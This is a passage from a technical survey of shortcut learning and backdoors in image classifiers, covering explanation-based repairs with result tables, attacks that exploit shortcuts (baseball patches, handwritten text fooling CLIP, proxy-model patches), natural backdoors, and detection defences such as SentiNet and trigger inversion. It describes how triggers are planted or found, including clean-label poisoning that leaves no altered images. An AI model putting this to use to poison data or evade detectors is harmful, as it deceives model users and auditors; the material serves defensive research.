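P-ClArC is harmless only if every useful property lies at right angles to the watermark vector v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose the network detects fur along the direction u = (0, 1), whose dot product with v is 0.8. After the projection, one extra unit of fur changes the activations along u by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the network loses 64% of its signal for fur, even in pictures that never had a watermark.

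Something similar happened with another cue in the "stole" class, rounded picture corners. Every picture with rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so the concept vector could represent the stole as well as the corners. At an intermediate layer, the projection correctly reduced the relevance of the corners. At a deeper layer, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the corners became more relevant. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because the corners never appeared without the stole.

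P-ClArC also applies the same projection to every class. Delzer and Bender point out that a property can be a shortcut for one class and legitimate evidence for another. RR-ClArC can avoid this problem by setting m to zero for the classes that need no correction.

A projection can also remove too little. When Achara and colleagues removed the gender direction from their skewed models, classification performance did not change, although simple classifiers could predict gender from the models' activations.

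### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure:

1. For each image, generate a counterfactual, which is a slightly altered version that changes the model's answer.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a human expert, whether the image now really belongs to the other class.
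3. If it does, give it the new label. If it doesn't, keep the original label.
4. Add the labelled counterfactuals to the training data and train the model again.

Suppose a model that associates watermarks with dogs is given an image of an unmarked cat. The easiest way to change its answer to "dog" may be to add a watermark. The teacher still labels the altered image "cat", and it joins the training data with that label. In a collection with 800 unmarked cats and 200 watermarked ones, adding 600 such images would make the two groups equal, and adding 600 unmarked dogs would balance the dogs. The teacher only has to recognise cats and dogs, without identifying the watermark as the problem.

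*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure. Delzer and Bender's trial used a narrower version that added only images whose true class had not changed, because the others mostly enlarge groups that are already well represented. They report that CFKD can work even if the cue always matches the label in the training data, because the generator creates the missing combinations of cue and label. Its weakness is that it depends on the generator to make realistic changes that reveal what the model uses.

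### Two repairs without explanations

Delzer and Bender compared these methods with two established repairs that use no explanations. Both repairs need a group label, such as "cat with watermark", for each image they use.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) tries to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average error on group g. In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those with larger past errors. A further adjustment adds C/√n to the error of a group with n images, so a group of 8 gets seven times the addition of a group of 392. A large network can simply memorise the few images in a small group, so the method also needs strong penalties on large weights or an early end to training.

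Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set with the same number of images from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the right features and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The size of the smallest group limits how many images the set can include from each group.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

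Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD, Group DRO and DFR. They used five sources of images:

| Images | Task | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the square dark or bright? | Background brightness |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint from the hospital |
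| Follicles | Has the ovarian follicle begun to grow? | Follicle size |

The researchers made two versions of each dataset except Follicles. The cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other in the symmetric version, and in 50% of one class and 2% of the other in the asymmetric version. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a minority group had only 8 images for training and 2 for validation. Follicles was too small to resample, so they kept its natural imbalance, in which about 83% of the follicles at the earliest stage were small and about 80% of the growing ones were large.

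They trained a standard network (ResNet-18) on each version, then applied every repair to it. On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network scored 97.5% on the validation images but 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% on its worst group.

These are the average accuracies over the four groups after each repair. Methods that need group labels received correct ones. The bottom row is the mean of the nine results above it.

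| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
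| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better. CFKD was the most consistent, ranking first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It was also the only method that substantially improved the blond-hair models, whose misleading cue, gender, was the most complex.

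However, most of CFKD's advantage came from the squares and faces. On the three medical datasets, CFKD averaged 79.3 and Group DRO 77.6. CFKD's 1.2-point lead over DFR on Follicles may amount to a single image, since the smallest group probably had only about 12 test images. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. The generated tissue images looked plausible, and the researchers could not explain the drop.

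The conditions also put the baselines at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reserved none, because that would have left even fewer for the original training. On every dataset except Follicles, DFR had only 32 images, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. This shortage of new images is a more likely explanation for DFR's results than the researchers' other suggestion, that retraining only the last layer may be too limited for simple cues. CFKD also retrained only the last layer, and it reached 94.5 on symmetric Squares. Group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the beginning of training.

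CFKD's teacher, by contrast, was a second network trained on balanced data. It stood in for a human expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 generated images for each 1,000-image dataset. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each method achieves with the same information or human effort.

The researchers were also not neutral, because Sidney Bender was first author of both CFKD papers and Ole Delzer co-wrote the 2025 one. Bender also led the development of the image generator used in the trial. The team reported CFKD's failure and released their code, but a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence, preferably one that gives DFR and Group DRO new images from the start.

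### Finding the groups

The other four methods were given correct group labels, which are rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the trial with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. SpRAy worked very well on Squares but produced no usable labels for either version of the blond-hair data. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there.

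SpRAy also grouped images by chance patterns. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the hospital's tint. It often grouped the blond-hair images by background colour. These patterns may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew cluster boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results.

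Poor labels can make a repair harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8 on Follicles, below the unrepaired network's 72.5. P-ClArC still improved every network for which labels were available.

### Choosing among repaired models

Each method has settings to choose, such as the layer for P-ClArC, and developers usually keep the version that does best on validation data. With only two validation images in a minority group, one more correct prediction raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5. This is more than the difference between many of the methods in the table, so chance can determine which version developers keep.

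On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC generalised best when applied at the sixth layer, but its validation score was highest at the first. On symmetric CelebA Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score reached only 57.0 on the test, although another of the top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the best model trained with correct labels. This difficulty in selecting a good model from validation scores affected methods with many settings most. Group DRO has few settings, which may explain why its gains were steadier.

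Choosing when to stop CFKD's training also requires no group labels. Delzer and Bender based this choice on the share of counterfactuals whose new class the teacher accepted. This share rises as the model's classifications come to match the teacher's, but it is only as reliable as the teacher and the generated images.

Ross and colleagues recommended choosing the penalty's weight, λ₁, without validation data, because those data can contain the same shortcut as the training data. They suggested increasing λ₁ until the penalty was about as large as the ordinary error, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Delzer and Bender set the strength of RR-ClArC's penalty by validation score, so it is unknown whether Ross and colleagues' rule would have led to better models.

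## Shortcuts as openings for attack, and triggers as features

An unrepaired shortcut lets outsiders control a model's output without touching the training data, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the horse tag onto an image of a Ferrari. A new hospital or camera breaks the link between a cue and a label by accident and only for some images, but an attacker can make the two conflict every time. The attacker only needs to know the cue and be able to add it to the input, and can learn the cue with the same methods auditors use to find shortcuts.

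### Patches suggested by an activation atlas

An activation atlas is a map of the patterns that one layer of a network responds to. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made one for *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* by running a million ImageNet photographs through the network InceptionV1 and recording the activations at one random position in each. They used an algorithm to lay out the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture that would produce that average. They also estimated which classes each average supported, using gradients much as Grad-CAM does.

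The atlas can also compare two similar classes. One of the patterns that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector apparently responded to both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers added a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". A detector for steam locomotives also seemed to help the network recognise scuba divers by their metal air tanks.

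Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the class under attack. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers picked the best corner and size for each photograph. They compared the patches with squares of random noise to check that the patches weren't just covering up the animal. They tested only one network, and they warn that many pairs of classes yield no useful patch. Patches optimised by a computer work far more reliably, but people found these by looking at a picture of the model's internals.

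The baseball works because the network uses one detector for two things that look alike. Nothing suggests that baseballs appear in photographs of sharks, so this is not quite a shortcut in the sense used so far. Noodles are closer to an ordinary spurious correlation. They shifted the network's output from "frying pan" towards "wok", and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles more often in woks. Counting which objects appear together in the data might therefore reveal the noodles but not the baseball, although the noodle patch was less effective than the baseball patch at lowering the score for the original class.

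### Written labels that misled CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text from the internet to match pictures to descriptions. In 2021 its developer, OpenAI, reported that some of its neurons respond to a concept in several forms. One "finance" neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and writing those characters over a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting worked too, so the attack needed, in OpenAI's words, "no more technology than pen and paper". The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an apple that was classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

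The attack came from learning how the model worked. According to the contribution notes in Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and proposed the attack once the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attack worked.

Written text is a reasonable cue for matching pictures with captions, since the caption of a shop sign photo may well include the shop's name. It becomes a shortcut only when someone uses the model to identify objects. Many later systems use CLIP to process images, and the weakness has persisted. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text in the pictures reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

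Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced the problem to particular attention heads, the parallel units that move information between parts of an image in each layer. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the later layers, with a separate set of features for each head, and scored the features in two ways:

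- **Clarity:** how similar to one another, on average, are the images that activate the feature? A feature for mallards responds to pictures that look alike, while a feature for lettering responds to pictures that share nothing but text.
- **Text attribution:** when the researchers add text to an image, how much of the feature's activation comes from the area with the text?

The two scores largely identified the same heads in the late layers. The researchers then stopped those heads from using information from the image patches. The table gives average accuracy at naming the object for five sizes of CLIP. It also includes results for *Dyslexify* (2025), an earlier defence that also works on attention heads but needs labelled images to find them.

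| Test pictures | No defence | Dyslexify | Heads chosen by clarity | Heads chosen by text attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, no added text | 81.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| RTA-100, misleading text | 55.1% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Disentangling, misleading text | 45.6% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| PAINT, misleading text | 55.1% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D, misleading text | 57.7% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 76.7% |

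The collections contain different pictures, so the gap between the top row and the others isn't entirely due to the text. The gains within each row are better evidence, because only the heads changed. They show that these heads carry much of the text's influence. Even so, on three of the four collections the defended models still misnamed more than a fifth of the objects. Naming objects doesn't require reading, so the small loss in the top row also understates the harm to some other uses. A model that has to read road signs would presumably lose more. Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for a picture without text, which reduced the loss on ordinary pictures to 0.2 or 0.3 points but gave up some of the protection.

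### Patch shortcuts found through a proxy model

The people who attacked InceptionV1 and CLIP could inspect the networks' activations. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, asked what an investigator could find with access only to a model's answers, task and training data. They trained a second model on the same data, looked for shortcuts in it, and tried them on the original.

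The second model, a BagNet, is easy to inspect because it scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. Its heatmap therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed to its answer. Both models had to say whether a street scene from a driving dataset contained a car. The hidden model was 97.5% accurate and the BagNet 97.0%. The researchers collected patches whose "car" scores were in the top 1% but which showed no part of a car, according to the dataset's pixel-by-pixel labels. Many showed buildings, vegetation or rubbish bins, and one showed a kerb.

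They then copied each patch to 198 positions in the scene it came from, one position at a time. The share of scenes without a car that the hidden model classified as "car" rose from 10% to 20%. For the BagNet itself, the share rose from 37% to 65%.

Any pasted rectangle creates unnatural edges, so the researchers also pasted in random patches without cars, and versions of the shortcut patches with their pixels shuffled or replaced by their average colour. On average, a shortcut patch fooled the hidden model in 20.6 of the 198 positions, a random patch in 11.9, and the shuffled or averaged versions in 5 to 8. The content of the patches mattered, but random patches had more than half the effect of shortcut patches. The patches worked best in the lower part of the picture, especially in the oncoming lane, where cars would often have appeared in the training images.

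Rosenzweig and colleagues chose a deliberately simple task, and they needed the training data and detailed labels to find the patches. But the two models shared only the task and the data. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it only partly, because another model trained on the same data may learn some of the same easy cues.

### Resistance to small changes can increase reliance on backgrounds

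The standard defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer finds the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that this can encourage shortcuts. One might expect the opposite, partly because some researchers had blamed shortcuts for models' weakness to small changes.

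They first analysed a linear model with weights θ, in which "core" features determine the answer and "spurious" features are merely correlated with them. If σ² is the ordinary average squared error and ε is the largest change the attacker may make, then the error under attack is

L = (1 − c²)σ² + (cσ + ε‖θ‖)², with c = √(2/π)

The term ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights, measured by a norm that depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Adversarial training therefore favors small weights, and one way to get them is to base predictions on more features.

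Suppose x₁ describes a bird and x₂ its background, and the two are always equal in the training data. The rules x₁ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ then give the same predictions on that data. Now suppose an attacker can change both inputs under an ℓ₂ limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes at ε. The attacker can shift the first rule's output by up to ε, but the second rule's by only about 0.71ε. Training against this attacker therefore favours the second rule, which uses the background.

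An ℓ∞ limit instead lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε, so the output of either rule can shift by ε and using the background doesn't help. It does help if the background varies on a larger scale. If x₂ is always three times x₁, the rule ⅓x₂ makes the same predictions, but its output can shift by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features.

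They then tested ten networks adversarially trained against ℓ₂ attacks, ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and ordinary networks of the same two designs. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with swapped backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in the ordinary networks for nine of the ℓ₂-trained networks and five of the ℓ∞-trained ones. In one ℓ₂-trained network, it fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary version. On images of waterbirds and landbirds, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than in an ordinary network for all ten ℓ₂-trained networks and six of the ℓ∞-trained ones.

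Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, so a drop on unfamiliar pictures could simply reflect that. Two other test sets help check this. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole photographs, which leaves the link between object and background intact. ObjectNet breaks that link by showing household objects in unusual positions and places. All the networks kept about the same fraction of their ordinary ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller fraction on ObjectNet. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

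A shortcut can even help a model resist attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted small photographs slightly red or green according to their class, and trained networks on datasets that differed in how reliably the tint predicted the class. When the test images kept the same tints, the networks trained with the more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, and their advantage was up to four times as large as on unattacked images. A high adversarial robustness score is therefore no evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, and an attacker who can change the whole background isn't bound by the tight limits on image changes used in training.

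### Backdoors that nobody planted

If a tag or a baseball reliably produces a particular wrong answer, it does the job of a backdoor trigger. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, wrote a definition that covers both. By their account, a model has a backdoor if someone can find a fixed transformation of the input that meets these conditions:

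- the model is accurate on ordinary inputs;
- the transformation sends most inputs of a class to the attacker's chosen answer;
- a person would still classify the transformed inputs correctly.

The definition doesn't mention how the backdoor got there. The researchers compare this with software, where a flaw can be a security hole whether a programmer left it by mistake or on purpose.

Tao and colleagues searched 56 models from the internet that had been trained normally on clean data, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built to find planted triggers, found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to one class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the model's prediction on 90% of the test reviews. They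 attribute the backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to model design and the training procedure.

The search that produced the total of 315 used a limit on the size of the change as a substitute for the third condition, because people could not check every altered image. A looser limit would presumably have given a higher total. The search also built its patterns by optimisation, so some of them may be more like adversarial noise than like a watermark or other cue that a person could name and look for in the training data.

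### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, drew a stronger conclusion from two examples in ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. This was a planted backdoor, but the altered training pictures were fairly realistic and every label was correct.

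The other example uses unaltered ImageNet pictures. A model trained on the ordinary "tennis ball" pictures can answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a photograph of something else. Earlier researchers had found the same effect in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where adding deer antlers to other pictures pushed the model's answer towards "deer".

Defenders often treat planted examples as outliers, meaning points that don't fit the rest of the data. That approach comes from statistics, where it works because statisticians make assumptions about the clean data, such as that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a cat in a hat might be a planted example or just an unusual photograph. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger can't be distinguished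 from a feature that was already there. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof, but it is hard to see what a detector could use to tell the two apart without such assumptions.

Existing defences do make assumptions, often without stating them, and each assumption gives an attacker something to violate.

| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Planted examples look different from clean ones in the network's activations | The attacker designs the examples to blend in |
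| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The trigger is a hat |
| Planted examples do not help the model on clean data | The planted examples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | The task depends on rare features |

### The trigger as the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one tied to the attack's success, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To make this precise, they define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Its support in a training set S is the set of examples that have it:

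Φ(S) = {(x, y) in S : φ(x) = 1}

Next, imagine training many models on random subsets of S. The output function g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature when the training subset contains exactly k others with it. "Output" here means the margin, which is the score for the example's given label minus the highest score for any other. The feature's strength is what one more example adds:

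s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For example, if the average margin on pictures with hats is 1.00 after training on 200 such pictures and 1.02 after training on 201, the hat feature's strength at 200 pictures is 0.02. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed may help a model a lot with that breed, while adding another picture containing sky changes very little, so sky is a weak feature.

The assumption compares the trigger with every other feature supported by the same number of examples, p. If each model trains on a fraction α of the data, the trigger's strength at αp must exceed that of each other feature by at least δ. The argument is that a successful backdoor must raise g from a low value with no planted examples to a high value with all of them, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. A stronger natural feature would make an even better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason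 why a defence should flag the weaker of the two.

Measuring a feature's strength directly would require knowing the feature, so the researchers estimated it with datamodels, which predict the margin on one example by summing a weight for each training example in the subset. A feature's strength is roughly the average weight that its examples have on one another, minus the average weight that all other examples have on them. If pictures with a trigger raise each other's margins by 0.05 on average and clean pictures raise those margins by 0.001, the estimate is 0.049. The researchers proved that if δ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error, the group of p examples that maximises this estimate is exactly the planted group.

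Finding that group exactly takes too long, so they ran a faster approximate search thousands of times and scored each training example by how often it appeared in the results. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one experiment) and trained a new model. The table gives attack success rates for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. ISPL is the rival defence that assumes planted examples don't help on clean data.

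| Planted examples | No defence | ISPL | Strongest-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% of the data (two triggers) | 87.9%, 50.5% | 0.7%, 0.6% | 0.8%, 1.2% |
| Wrong labels, 5% (two triggers) | 96.4%, 99.2% | 0.7%, 0.8% | 1.4%, 2.3% |
| Correct labels, images also distorted, 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct labels, images also distorted, 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 5% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
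| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

ISPL did slightly better on the first six attacks and much worse on the last two. In those two, the planted pictures were ordinary members of their class with a small mark added, so they probably helped the model on clean data, which would break ISPL's assumption. The strongest-feature method worked on all eight, but deleting so much data lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Each experiment also required training 100,000 small models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. The triggers were all small patterns in tiny images, so it is unknown whether the method would find the hats.

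### When the assumption fails

The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments because the attack was too effective. With 5% of the data altered, a random half of the training set still contained about 1,250 planted examples. These were enough to establish the backdoor fully, so adding one more changed nothing and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated planted from clean examples with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven experiments. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised it to 0.99. But the researchers knew which examples were planted, and a real defender would have to find the right subset size without that knowledge.

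A more basic problem is that even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, and the method deletes the top-scoring 10% of examples regardless. It might remove the pictures of a rare dog breed, for example. A defender may want to delete a natural trigger, since an attacker could exploit it, but the deletion is not evidence of tampering.

### Judging intent

Explanations also cannot show whether a shortcut was planted deliberately. A heatmap or a removal test may establish that a hat pushes a model towards "cat", but the model would behave the same way whether someone had planted the hats or its developers had happened to collect pictures of cats in costume. The repair may be the same in both cases, but deciding whether to trust the supplier's other data requires evidence about where the examples came from.

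Such evidence sometimes exists. The repository that the PASCAL VOC pictures came from innocently explains the horse tag, and the vendor of the deepfake detector that reacted to a watermark could trace the cue to its training data. But if pictures of many different things all carry the same red square and the same wrong label, an accident is hard to believe.

A careful attacker could avoid leaving that kind of evidence. The pasted hats came with correct labels, so comparing the files with the originals would reveal the tampering, but checking the labels would not. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes how everyday objects already present in genuine public photographs become triggers when someone changes only the labels. An attacker who chose which genuine, correctly labelled photographs to include would leave neither altered images nor wrong labels, and an investigator would have to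 rely on records of who chose the photographs and why.

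## Trials of trigger detection in image classifiers

Khaddaj and colleagues searched for triggers in the training data, but a company that buys a finished classifier usually doesn't have that data. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe two kinds of defence that such a buyer can still use. Input checks screen each incoming image for a trigger, while model inspections look for a backdoor in the classifier. Checking inputs is easier because the triggered image is available to examine, but it detects an attack only once the attack is under way. Inspecting the model could prevent the attack, but the investigator has only clean images to work with.

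### Catching a triggered image with SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, designed an input check for triggers that occupy one small region and work on almost any image. Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a stop sign with a flower sticker on it and answers "warning sign". SentiNet then does the following:

1. Make a Grad-CAM heatmap for "warning sign" and keep every area that scores at least 15% of the maximum.
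2. Cut the photograph into segments, find the two other classes that the segments most strongly suggest, and make a heatmap for each. Subtracting these areas from the original region gives tighter candidate regions.
3. Paste each candidate region onto 100 clean images and count how many the classifier now calls "warning sign".
4. Paste the same shapes again, filled with random noise, and record the classifier's average confidence.
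5. Compare both numbers with those that clean photographs produce, and raise an alarm if they fall well outside the usual range.

SentiNet includes the noise test because a large region can change the classifier's answer just by covering the object. If the classifier stays confident when noise covers the same area, covering the object did not cause the change. A trigger therefore tends to score high on both measures. SentiNet learns the usual range of scores from clean images alone, so it needs no examples of triggers.

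The pasting matters more than the heatmap, because every heatmap has a brightest region, even when the image has no trigger. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, that region may well be the dog's face. Pasting the face onto 100 other photographs will seldom make the classifier label them all as dogs, whereas a trigger has to change the classification of most images to be useful to the attacker. The heatmap only narrows down what to paste. It can include some of the surroundings and the test will still work, but if it misses the trigger altogether, the pasting won't reveal it.

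Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored networks and an untampered one. They attacked the untampered network with an adversarial patch, a pattern computed after training to force a particular answer, in this case "toaster". The detection rates include only images that had fooled the classifier.

| Classifier and attack | Attacks caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, square trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
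| Road signs, flower trigger | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, printed patch filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The road-sign result is by far the weakest. The researchers blame the coarse heatmaps, whose 12-by-12 grid probably took in irrelevant parts of the sign. With a false-alarm rate of 13.1%, SentiNet would raise roughly 150 false alarms for every real detection if one stop sign in 1,000 had the flower on it. Even with a faster implementation, the researchers estimate that it would add about 2.5 seconds per image, which is a long time for a moving car.

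SentiNet also detected patches on the untampered network, so an alarm does not show that anyone tampered with the model. A tennis ball that reliably made the model answer "tennis ball" might also cause an alarm.

The researchers also attacked SentiNet, their own defence. An attacker who could add noise to the whole image could move the Grad-CAM heatmap at will. When the noise had to stay inside the patch, the heatmap stayed close to the patch, and shrinking the heatmap made the patch less effective. This second result is good evidence that SentiNet works against small stickers, but not that it works against a trigger that covers the whole image.

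### Using triggers to grade heatmaps

Researchers can also use triggers to test explanations, as they do with other planted artifacts. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 ImageNet classifiers and gave triggered images to seven heatmap methods. They drew a box around the area that each heatmap highlighted and measured two things:

- **Overlap:** the area shared by this box and the trigger's true box, divided by the area that the two cover together.
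- **Recovery rate:** how often the classifier returns to the correct answer when the original pixels replace everything inside the highlighted box.

Half of the classifiers had a single grey square as the trigger, either in the corner or at a random position. Averaging the published figures for those 18 gives:

| Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
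| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided-backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps, and feature ablation hides fixed blocks of pixels one at a time. No method was best for every network. The two measures can also give conflicting results. On one network with a small corner trigger, Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.16 but its recovery rate was 100%, because its box was far too big and covered the whole trigger.

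Larger triggers were harder to remove. LIME's average recovery rate was 94% for squares 20 pixels wide and 67% for squares 60 pixels wide. In one type of network, the plain gradient marked only the edges of a large square, and the untouched middle still set off the backdoor. This is a problem for defences that try to clean an image instead of rejecting it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one such defence, Februus, which cuts out the suspicious region and fills in the hole. Februus has to generate the missing pixels, while Lin and colleagues could copy them from the original.

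In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 16 methods and two networks, but measured how well each heatmap correlated with the area the trigger actually covered. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and plain gradients, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

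Oddly, occlusion came first in this test but last for recovery in the other. Lin and colleagues used default settings and found that occlusion did worse when the trigger's position varied, because its window moves in fixed steps. A different window might have changed the ranking. The measures also differ, since a correlation uses the whole heatmap and a box uses only its outline. In both studies, heatmaps often marked a trigger poorly even when it was in the image, which is a further reason to rely on the pasting step.

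### A few black pixels on a chest X-ray

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 14 diseases in the NIH chest X-rays after adding a small patch of black pixels to 40% of the training images. With a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered X-rays. The network's best AUROC on clean X-rays was 0.851, compared with 0.846 for a network without the backdoor, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

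The researchers then made Grad-CAM heatmaps for one X-ray with and without the trigger. Adding the trigger shifted the focus of the last layer's heatmap from the lungs towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. A heatmap from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely, presumably because a few black pixels are a simple pattern that the network detects in its earlier layers.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest that such heatmaps could help radiologists question an unreasonable answer. But they show only one example and report no detection rate, and a radiologist would not have the clean copy for comparison. The middle-layer heatmap of the clean X-ray also had some stray highlights. They did not study triggers placed over a plausible site of disease, which would be even harder to notice. Their attack also altered 40% of the training images, much more than most attacks do.

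### Judging a model from clean images

Without a triggered image, one option is to reconstruct the trigger. This is called trigger inversion, and the best-known early version is Neural Cleanse. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ‖m‖

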